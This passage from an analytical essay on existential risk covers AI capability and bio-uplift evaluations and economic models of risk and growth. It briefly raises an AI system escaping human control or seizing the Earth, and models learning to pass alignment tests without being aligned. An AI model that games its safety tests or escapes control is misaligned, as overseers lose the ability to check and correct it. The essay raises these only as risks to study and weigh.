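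Newer models are already more capable. METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it "a substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. This difficulty weakens any safety argument that depends on knowing what a model cannot do.

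The same difficulty arises with a related danger, that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was part of a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust. Much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, even by people who had seen it.

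Two forecasting groups have shortened their estimates of how long the limits might last. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. *Nextgov/FCW* reported that month that the other group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

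These forecasts are about capability, so someone could accept all of them and still expect a good outcome. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, a quantity METR found very hard to interpret. The forecasts may well be several years too early. But the tournament's participants underestimated progress, and METR's reason for a low rating would no longer hold even if progress were only half as fast as the group expects.

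### AI and biological weapons

The second case is a controlled experiment in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt tasks related to making a virus in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference.

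Only nine people finished, four with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The results suggest that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but that can't be assumed to hold for later models or for people who already have some training.

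By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns help with known weapons. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's strict biological safeguards by saying that it had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" (reply reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

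These thresholds mark dangers far smaller than existential catastrophe, since a known pathogen could kill very many people without threatening the species. But they suggest that one protection, the shortage of people with the necessary skill, is weakening.

The August report also contains an example of an estimate that rose after the danger did. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it found a gap in its misuse filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

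### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Even survival until 2100 would be very weak evidence for the tournament's superforecasters over its experts. The chance of survival is 94% if the experts' 6% risk estimate is right and 99% if the superforecasters' 1% estimate is right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 to 1.

One person's estimates also shift with the wording and the occasion. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. In one, he called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. In the other, he put the existential threat at more than 50%. The second remark had no time limit, so the two may be compatible, but someone who read them side by side could still conclude that the danger had grown fivefold.

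The evidence behind estimates of AI risk is thin. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. If so, an estimate for the whole century is much less certain than a single percentage makes it look.

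Some estimates are still more informative than others. Ord's claim that nuclear risk had risen since 2020 rests on events that anyone can check, and it could be right even if his estimate of 1 in 1,000 is wrong by a factor of ten. His claim that this century is eighteen times as dangerous as the last is right only if his totals for both centuries are roughly correct, and this century's total depends mostly on a judgement about AI. METR's rating covers only named models up to a given date, but METR gives a reason for it, so readers can tell what would overturn it.

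A low risk rating for current models is also compatible with a high forecast of future risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 report that found a very low risk. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt and oppress one another. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate with no track record to check it against. But it is consistent with the report's finding about the models of summer 2025, because most of the danger he has in mind would come from models that nobody had built yet.

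## Could economic growth make the risk rise and then fall?

In economics, a Kuznets curve describes something that rises and then falls as a society grows richer. Pollution is a common example. Poor societies put up with smoke in exchange for goods, then pay to clean it up as they get richer. On an existential risk Kuznets curve, the hazard rate rises while people adopt dangerous technologies, then falls once they are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. A society on the rising side could have a low hazard rate today, a higher one in a century and still a good chance of a long future.

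### Aschenbrenner's first model

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner first circulated *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2019, though it is usually cited as a 2020 working paper. In his model, people divide their labour and research between consumption goods and safety goods, such as cleaner energy and better locks on nuclear weapons. The hazard rate rises with total consumption, C, and falls with total safety goods, H. In his simulation it is proportional to C^0.4/H^0.3, so if both totals double, the hazard rate rises by about 7%. If a society always gave safety the same share of its effort, its hazard rate would rise as it grew, and it would eventually destroy itself.

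But people have a reason to raise that share as they grow richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more by comparison. In the simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and still rising, and about 95% of workers produce consumption goods. Later, enough workers and scientists move into safety that the hazard rate starts to fall.

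In the model, the hazard rate can also keep rising even when nearly everyone works on safety, if growth adds to the danger strongly enough. With exponents of 0.75 and 0.45 instead of 0.4 and 0.3, catastrophe is certain at the low end of the range that Aschenbrenner cites for the productivity of research, but avoidable at the high end. He could find no good data on safety spending to settle the matter. He inferred from the past century that growth adds to the danger, because output and risk both seem to have grown even though the share of effort spent on safety rose from almost nothing. That inference assumes that risk has risen, so the model can explain such a rise but is not independent evidence of one.

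### Moving faster through the same dangers

The 2024 version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, begins with a simpler case that has no economics in it. The hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A, which always increases. Some levels may be more dangerous than others. To find cumulative risk, X, we can add up the hazard rate over levels of technology instead of over time. If technology advances at speed Ȧ, society spends dA/Ȧ years crossing a small range dA. Therefore

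X = ∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

The hazard at each level is fixed, so speed affects only how long society is exposed to it. If society moves through every level twice as fast, it spends half as long at each, and cumulative risk halves. A fall in cumulative risk from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of survival from 82% to 90%.

The hazard rate may climb faster at first, as in the earlier example of a society that skips a century. In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether this is an "illusion of risky growth".

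If cumulative risk is infinite, a permanent acceleration can sometimes help, but a temporary one cannot, because the remaining risk is still infinite. Suppose the hazard rate per century is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows as 1 + t, with t in centuries, the hazard rate falls so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite. If A grows as (1 + t)² instead, cumulative risk is 1, and the chance of survival rises from zero to 37%.

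The argument holds only if society stays ahead of its old schedule after speeding up. Jumping briefly to a more dangerous technology and then returning to the old schedule adds risk and saves no time. The argument also covers only speeding up everything at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes it easier to engineer pathogens may well reduce the risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

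This first step also does not show that the higher levels of technology are safe. If they are not, catastrophe is certain however fast or slowly technology advances. The second half of the model is meant to explain why the danger might end.

### Why a richer society might pay for safety

The hazard rate now depends on policy as well as technology:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

Here A is the most that people could consume with existing technology, and x is the fraction they choose to consume. They give up the rest for safety, by spending on things such as disease monitoring or by banning profitable but risky production. The constant δ̄ scales the hazard rate. The exponent α sets how fast new technology raises the hazard rate if policy stays the same, and β sets how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β is greater than both α and 1.

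Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep their old level of consumption and put all the new capacity into safety, x falls to ½ and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves. Whenever β exceeds α, people can buy more safety without becoming poorer. If β were no greater than α, they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

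An imagined planner chooses x to maximise people's welfare, giving less weight to later years. The welfare from consuming C is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1.5, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 65% each time consumption doubles.

Suppose the planner raises x by 1%. Consumption rises by 1%, which adds C^(1−γ)/100 to welfare. The hazard rate rises by about β%, which costs βδv/100, where v is the expected value of humanity's future. As long as the gain is larger, the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually the two become equal, and the planner then adjusts x to keep them equal, which means that

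δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv)

If γ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit no matter how rich people become, so v has a limit too. But consumption keeps growing, so the hazard rate has to fall, eventually halving each time consumption quadruples if γ is 1.5. With a lower γ, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner never makes the world safe enough.

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run, with the paper's other numbers | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
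|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |
| 1 | falls in proportion to 1/t | 0 |
| 1.5 | falls by about 0.4% a year | 65% from today |

Survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. Most estimates of γ are above 1, but economists derive them from how people work and invest. Those choices involve moderate changes in income, so they are only indirect evidence of what a society would give up to avoid extinction.

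Even if the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, and so cares little about the distant future, growing wealth is enough to make the risk eventually fall. This is the main theoretical support in the model for a time of perils, since it gives a reason for the danger to end.

### The same low hazard, twice

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard rate starts at 0.024% a year, reaches 0.1% today and peaks at about 0.18% in 25 years. They chose the numbers to match a widely used estimate of current risk and to make the graph clear, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

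After the peak, the hazard rate in the simulation takes almost five centuries to return to 0.024%, its level in 1949. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 62% from 1949 but about 94% from the later date, so the present hazard rate alone isn't enough to determine that chance.

The risk also falls slowly after its peak. Only about 8% of the cumulative risk still to come occurs before the peak, so such a time of perils lasts for centuries. The risk falls faster under other assumptions. In one variant, safety measures fail independently, so three measures that each fail one time in ten all fail together only once in a thousand. The hazard rate then eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%.

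In the main version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate rises only while people sacrifice nothing for safety, which hardly fits a century of arms control and environmental law. They show that a small change to the model fixes this. If the first safety measures are extremely effective relative to the sacrifice they require, people adopt some of them early, and the hazard rate still rises for a time before it falls.

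In this model, policy strengthens the case for faster growth. Faster growth brings forward the time when people are rich enough to spend a lot on safety, and the prospect of a richer future makes humanity more worth protecting now. But a modest acceleration helps only slightly. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%.

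Very slow growth does more harm. With the same numbers, if technology grew only as a power of time, that power would have to exceed 5 for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner concludes in the magazine essay *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky".

Someone who cares about how long humanity lasts, not just whether it lasts indefinitely, may disagree. If γ is 0.5, catastrophe is certain whatever people do, and growth brings the hazard rate to 0.5% a year, at which humanity would last 200 years on average. If technology had stayed at its 1949 level for good, humanity would have lasted about 4,200 years.

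### When safety runs on its own clock

The case for speed is weaker if safety depends on things such as treaties, which may not speed up along with technology. In the earlier example, in which technology advances as (1 + t)^k and safety improves only with time, cumulative risk is

∫ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If technology accelerates so that k rises from 0.5 to 0.75, cumulative risk doubles from 2 to 4 and the chance of survival falls from 13.5% to 1.8%. At a k of 1.5, there is no chance at all.

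A safeguard that arrives on a fixed date has a similar effect. If a technology with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year arrives in 30 years, and the treaty that makes it safe takes 50 years to negotiate, people face the danger for 20 years and the cumulative risk is 0.04. If faster research brings the technology forward by 20 years but the treaty still takes 50, they face it for 40 years and the cumulative risk doubles to 0.08.

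Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a version of this problem for AI. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and making them safer. Delay adds state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, but it gives the laboratory time to learn. If the laboratory first spends a year entirely on safety research, its computing power quadruples in that time. It can then develop new models at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can put much of the rest into more safety work.

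The chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 75% at full speed. Doing safety research first can cut it to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a set limit and the delay within 12 months. Both percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard rate. If the research turned out to be useless, the delay would only add to the risk.

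Gan's result does not contradict the change of variables. The laboratory reaches each level of technology with more safety knowledge than it would otherwise have had, so it isn't following the same path more slowly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* draws a similar practical lesson from models in which richer societies value safety more. It proposes directing effort towards goals other than faster science, but does not propose a programme to slow science down.

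### When the danger lies in discovery itself

In the EA Forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through the rain. State risk is like falling rain, where running keeps you drier because you spend less time under it. Transition risk is like raindrops hanging motionless in the air, where you would hit the same number at any speed.

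Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for both by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is again the speed of technological progress. We still divide by Ȧ when we add up the risk over levels of technology, so the risk of each step is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If a stretch of development has a cumulative risk of 0.2 at the present speed, doubling the speed changes that risk to 0.2 × 2^(ζ−1).

| How strongly speed itself adds danger (ζ) | Cumulative risk at double speed | Chance of survival |
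|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 67% |

Above 1, acceleration adds to the total. This could happen if several dangerous experiments at once overwhelmed the people who had to supervise them.

Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which the speed of growth does not change the total risk, is the case in which ζ is exactly 1. But people can avoid the later risks by stopping growth, and if γ is above 1, they should do so once they are rich enough. With γ at 1.5 and a risk of about 7% per doubling of consumption, they should stop once consumption is 36 times the level at which life is barely worth living. If the risk per doubling is 0.7%, they should stop at about 2,600 times that level.

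In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones applies similar reasoning to AI. Even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, as *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!) summarises it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's welfare formula shows why. Suppose people already consume nine times the level at which life is barely worth living, which is roughly the present level in the simulation. They should accept at most a 33% risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption if γ is 1.5, but only 11% if it is 2 and about 1% if it is 3. Jones finds that they might accept more if AI also helped people to live longer, because they would then be trading one risk of death against another.

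Trammell and Aschenbrenner reject the assumption that a society that stops growing is perfectly safe. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), transition risk can cap the safest growth rate, but that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

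The safest growth rate may be above zero but still slower than today's. Suppose a stretch of development carries a state risk of 0.1 and a transition risk of 0.025 at today's speed, and ζ is 2 for the transition risk. Doubling the speed changes both risks to 0.05, so the total falls from 0.125 to 0.1. If the two starting figures are swapped, halving the speed lowers the total to 0.1, and doubling it raises the total to about 0.21. Whether speeding up or slowing down is safer therefore depends on which kind of risk is larger, which can't be determined from the model.

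2PM goes further than this by calling speed "the only instrument that compresses exposure". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their main model, growth lowers the risk largely because it leads people to impose severe regulation sooner.

Policy can also make acceleration safer where there is transition risk. Once people are making sacrifices for safety, faster development gives them a reason to make larger ones. In the 2024 model, acceleration then lowers cumulative risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. This high limit depends on the assumption that one safety effort can cover many experiments. That is true of monitoring waste water for new diseases, but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory needs separately.

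Estimates differ on how much existential risk a halt to economic growth would remove. One reader on the EA Forum started from Ord's estimate of about 19% for human-made risks over a century and guessed that a halt would leave between 0.3% and 4%. A defender of the model replied that most of Ord's 19% comes from technologies not yet developed. If the present rate is 1% per century and existing weapons and an unstable climate account for most of it, a halt would lower it only to something like 0.8%. Both may be right, because a permanent halt could avoid most of the coming century's risk but would leave the present risk in place indefinitely.

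### Does consumption cause the danger?

Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's first model is the best argument for a time of perils, but he doubts its central assumption that consumption is the source of danger. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology instead. If so, a society could limit its consumption and remain just as exposed to them.

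A defender in the forum discussion explained the original assumption with an example from biology. Knowing how to engineer organisms does no harm by itself, but many laboratories producing exotic organisms might. The defender conceded that the assumption may not hold for AI, where the damage might be done once anybody knows how to build a certain system.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model meets Thorstad's objection, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. This answers the objection only in part, because people can still lower the hazard rate by giving up consumption, and the assumption that β exceeds α guarantees that they can do so faster than technology raises it. Thorstad's objection therefore becomes a doubt about that assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for dangers that come from widespread production or that monitoring can catch, but it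 would be false for a weapon that anyone could make at home if no amount of spending could stop its use.

There is a little evidence about β. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that well-chosen programmes costing $400 billion would reduce the next decade's risk of 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points. Spending 0.06% of the world's consumption would thus lower the risk by about 5%, which implies a β above 86. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take this only as a sign that safety spending has diminishing returns. The estimate concerns the best measures available now, so it is a poor guide to what much greater spending would achieve, and it does not measure α.

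### Rivals do not act like one planner

Shulman objects to the planner. A commenter in the same forum discussion relays his argument that rivalry drives the danger at any level of wealth. A government that fears conquest may build a dangerous weapon even if its citizens are very rich, because they have more to lose if their country falls behind.

Competition could weaken safety in a milder way, through neglect. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and each bears the full cost of its own restraint but gets only a tenth of the benefit. In the simulation, the hazard rate then peaks at about 0.9% a year in a little over a century, instead of 0.18% in 25 years. The chance of survival from today is about 10% instead of 65%. The hazard rate still falls eventually, because people in all ten countries become rich enough to pay for safety despite the poor return.

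Shulman's objection is more serious because a country can gain power over its rivals by risking everyone's survival. Growing wealth need not reduce the temptation to do so, and the hazard rate may never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their policy result assumes good policy, and that a severe and lasting failure could reverse it. They also cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that present policy is far from ideal even by the standards of people with ordinary concern for the future.

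The high estimate of β supports that argument. If β were 87 and everything else in the simulation stayed the same, a sensible planner would already be giving up 3 or 4% of consumption and would have cut the hazard rate by about 95%. Ord estimated that people spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though this figure leaves out much regulation and many programmes with other purposes. Either reducing risk costs much more than Shulman and Thornley think, or governments are not spending on it as the model's planner would.

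Rich countries paid to clean their own air, and their own citizens got the benefit. Reducing existential risk is more like limiting climate change, which has been harder to agree on because each country pays for a benefit that mostly goes to others. The fall in local pollution is therefore weak evidence for a Kuznets curve in existential risk.

Growiec and Prettner accept that a society which sees the danger growing may shift its effort to safety and lower the hazard rate, unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it. They leave this response out of their calculations, so the hazard rate there never falls.

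They describe their assumptions as conservative, because the hazard rate grows much more slowly than consumption. Over a long period, though, these assumptions are more pessimistic than the Kuznets curve. If consumption grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.0002 percentage points each year, the hazard rate is only 0.02% a year after a century. But the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%, and of surviving three thousand about 1 in 8,000. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the danger climbs much faster at first, yet people have a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. The difference comes almost entirely from whether people respond to the danger.

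### A mountain ahead

The 2020 essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020) argues that faster growth shrinks "the area under the risk curve". Readers of the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* wondered whether this still holds if the risk is low today and humanity is far from reaching a very high peak. One suggested that it probably doesn't.

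In the model, a higher peak in risk makes faster growth more valuable, provided that humanity has to go through the same rise and fall in risk at any speed and that growing faster doesn't increase the risk at each stage. If the hazard rate adds up to 3 over the whole rise and fall, humanity has a 5% chance of surviving it. Growing twice as fast halves that total to 1.5 and raises the chance to 22%.

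The worry has more force if people might find a way to reduce the later risk. Waiting adds risk roughly equal to the present hazard rate multiplied by the time spent waiting. At 0.01% a year, a ten-year delay adds 0.001 to cumulative risk. If people used those years to cut the cumulative risk of the later, more dangerous period from 0.5 to 0.49, the delay would remove ten times as much risk as it added. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the same delay would add ten times as much risk as it removed. Pausing to prepare therefore adds less risk when the present risk is low, but a pause in which nobody learns anything useful still increases the total.

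People who care mainly about the next few generations have another reason to slow technology. If the period of high risk is a century away, slowing down may let those generations live out their lives before it begins, even if the delay slightly lowers humanity's chance of lasting for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can justify such a slowdown in their model.

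The timing of the peak also affects whether wealth can help. Several readers pointed out that Aschenbrenner's graphs cover many centuries, while AI might bring the decisive danger within decades. At 2% growth, income takes 35 years to double. If the danger arrives in ten years, people will be only about 22% richer when they have to decide how much to spend on safety. A defender replied that faster growth could shorten the model's timescale, which is plausible if AI produces that growth. But the new wealth would then arrive with the danger, and governments would have to turn it into working safeguards within a few years.

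## What follows if the risk never falls?

If nothing, including growing wealth, ever reduces the risk, humanity's expected future is short. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average. A high risk today could be followed by either a short future like this or one that lasts millions of years, depending on what happens to the risk later.

### The time of perils

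The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, he imagined intelligent beings on many planets discovering science and gaining immense powers to save and take lives. Some civilisations limit how they use these powers and survive, while others destroy themselves.

In *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research institute Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) credits the general idea to Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future lives. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord took up the idea in *The Precipice* and compared humanity to a young person whose power has outgrown their wisdom.

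The EA Forum's *Time of perils* defines the hypothesis as the view that we now live in a period of unusually high existential risk. Under that definition, the risk could be high by past standards and never fall. Thorstad's definition is stricter because it also requires the risk to drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. He calls the view that the risk is very high this century "existential risk pessimism", and treats the later drop as a further claim. The risk must then stay low for humanity to have a very long future.

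### What is one safer century worth?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out what a permanent danger would mean. Let r be the risk in each century and v the value of each century that humanity survives, and assume that every catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

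v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is therefore worth 4v at a risk of 20% per century, and 999v at 0.1%.

If a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries, it raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which comes to v/r. The programme is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv.

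A higher risk makes the programme more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but it also shortens the future humanity can expect afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. Halving a risk of 20% is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%, and even removing the risk for a whole century is worth only one extra century.

In *High risk, low reward*, the journal version of his paper, Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk threatens the "astronomical value thesis", the claim that the best ways available now to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) points out that people often assume pessimism strengthens the case for reducing the risk.

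Another century of human life is still worth a lot. With 8 billion people alive, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 80 billion years of human life. But cutting it by a trillionth would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The higher the risk per century, the less a reduction of a given number of percentage points is worth. Removing 0.1 percentage points of this century's risk is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

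Thorstad then makes the model more favourable to reducing risk by letting value grow over time. If the Nth century from now is N times as valuable as this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20% and 50v when it is 0.2%. If the Nth century is N² times as valuable, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth in value matters much less when the risk is high, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the most valuable centuries.

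He also considers programmes that reduce the risk in every future century. If the risk starts at 20% per century, permanently cutting that risk by a tenth is worth only about 0.56v. Cutting it by nine-tenths, which would still leave humanity facing a 2% risk every century, is worth 45v.

### A low risk now and a higher one later

Thorstad applies the model to constant and falling risks. The following calculations, which are not his, extend it to a rising risk. Suppose the risk is r₁ this century and r₂ in every later century. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by r₁, and survival is worth v + v(1 − r₂)/r₂, or v/r₂. Removing the risk is therefore worth r₁v/r₂.

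| Risk this century | Risk in every later century | Value of removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | v |
| 10% | 10% | v |
| 10% | 0.1% | 100v |

If the risk is about to rise from 0.1% to 10%, removing it for this century is worth only as much as one extra year. This is partly because there is little risk to remove. The later danger also shortens the future that people are protecting, so each percentage point removed is worth less.

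The result is different if the programme has lasting effects. Suppose work done now cannot change this century's risk of 0.1% but lowers the risk in every later century from 10% to 9%. That work is worth about 1.1v, or 111 times as much as eliminating this century's risk. Someone who expects the danger to grow therefore has good reason to look for protections that will still work when it does.

The risk may also rise and then fall. If it is 0.1% this century, 10% in each of the next two and 0.1% in every century after that, removing this century's risk is worth 0.8v, about 80 times as much as when the risk stays at 10%. Removing the next century's risk is worth about 90v.

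All these figures assume that the programme prevents a catastrophe rather than delaying it. If a ban moves a dangerous transition from this century to the next without making it safer, the risk moves with it, and humanity gains at best the time in between.

### How short must the danger be, and how safe the future?

In Thorstad's model of the time of perils, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level for ever. If the safe future is worth V, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

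fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V

The first term covers the dangerous period and is always less than fv, so any very large value has to come from the second term. The second term shrinks as the dangerous period gets longer, because humanity becomes less likely to reach the safe future. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if it starts at 20%.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% per century | Value if it is 0.1% | Value if it is 0.01% |
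|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's text gives 160v for a two-century danger followed by a risk of 0.1%, but his formula and his own table give 16v.)

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend heavily on getting through it. The other has to survive a whole year, which is practically impossible, and would do better to enjoy the time they have left.

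Even at the lowest later risk in the table, humanity would survive for an average of only about a million years. For a future of billions of years, the risk would have to be far lower.

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, also published by Rethink Priorities, gives a more detailed version of the model. It calculates risk by year instead of by century and compares 20 combinations of future risk and growth in value. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% over the century, and then 0.01% a year. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now, assuming the world ends after 10,000 years in any case.

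Without that end date, the same programme would be worth about 45 years. The programme would be worth 20 years if the dangerous period lasted five centuries instead of one, 8 if it lasted ten, and only 2.5 if it never ended.

Muñoz Morán's main results are for a programme that cuts the risk by one part in 10,000. If its effects last five years and every year is equally valuable, the programme is worth about 18 times as much in a time of perils as under a constant risk. If the value of each year grows with the cube of time, it is worth about 160,000 times as much. The case for a very large value therefore depends on assumptions about growth as well as risk.

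He also considers a future with a second dangerous period, which he calls another "great filter". This second filter lowers the value of the five-year programme by about a fifth, but raises it by about a fifth if the programme's effects last 2,000 years, presumably because the programme then protects people in both periods.

Making protection last longer is most valuable when its effects would otherwise be brief. In a time of perils with constant value, extending the effects from five years to 50 makes a programme ten times as valuable, but extending them from 50 to 500 only a little more than doubles its value. Muñoz Morán doubts that effects usually last more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have taken the same action later anyway.

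*Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the analysis, points out that his default settings also keep the risk from ever falling below 1 in 10,000 a year. At that minimum, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10⁴³. If the minimum were ten times lower, the safe period would be worth about ten times as much if every year had the same value, and about 10,000 times as much if the value of each year grew with the cube of time.

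### Why might the danger end?

Thorstad thinks pessimists need a separate argument that the risk will later fall. They generally believe the risk is high because people have invented powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. He thinks an existential risk Kuznets curve is among the best arguments for a fall, but he has doubts about it, as described earlier.

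**Space settlement.** Sagan thought every surviving civilisation would have to spread into space, and Ćirković argues that humanity has no other way to survive in the long run. Thorstad agrees that asteroids or supervolcanoes are very unlikely to destroy two planets in quick succession. But natural risk is a tiny part of Ord's estimate of existential risk this century. If settlements removed all of it and all the existential risk from climate change, the estimate would fall only from 16.7% to about 16.6%.

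Settlements on Mars would give much less protection against the dangers that Ord considers greatest. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists could stop an AI system able to take control of the Earth, and suspects that people who could release a pathogen across the Earth could also get it to another planet. Settlements many light years apart could have years of warning, but building them would take millennia, and at a risk of 20% per century, humanity would probably not survive that long. Some writers also think that expanding into space would add to the danger, for example by leading to military conflict.

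Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. Bostrom once wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord adds that humanity as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people changed little.

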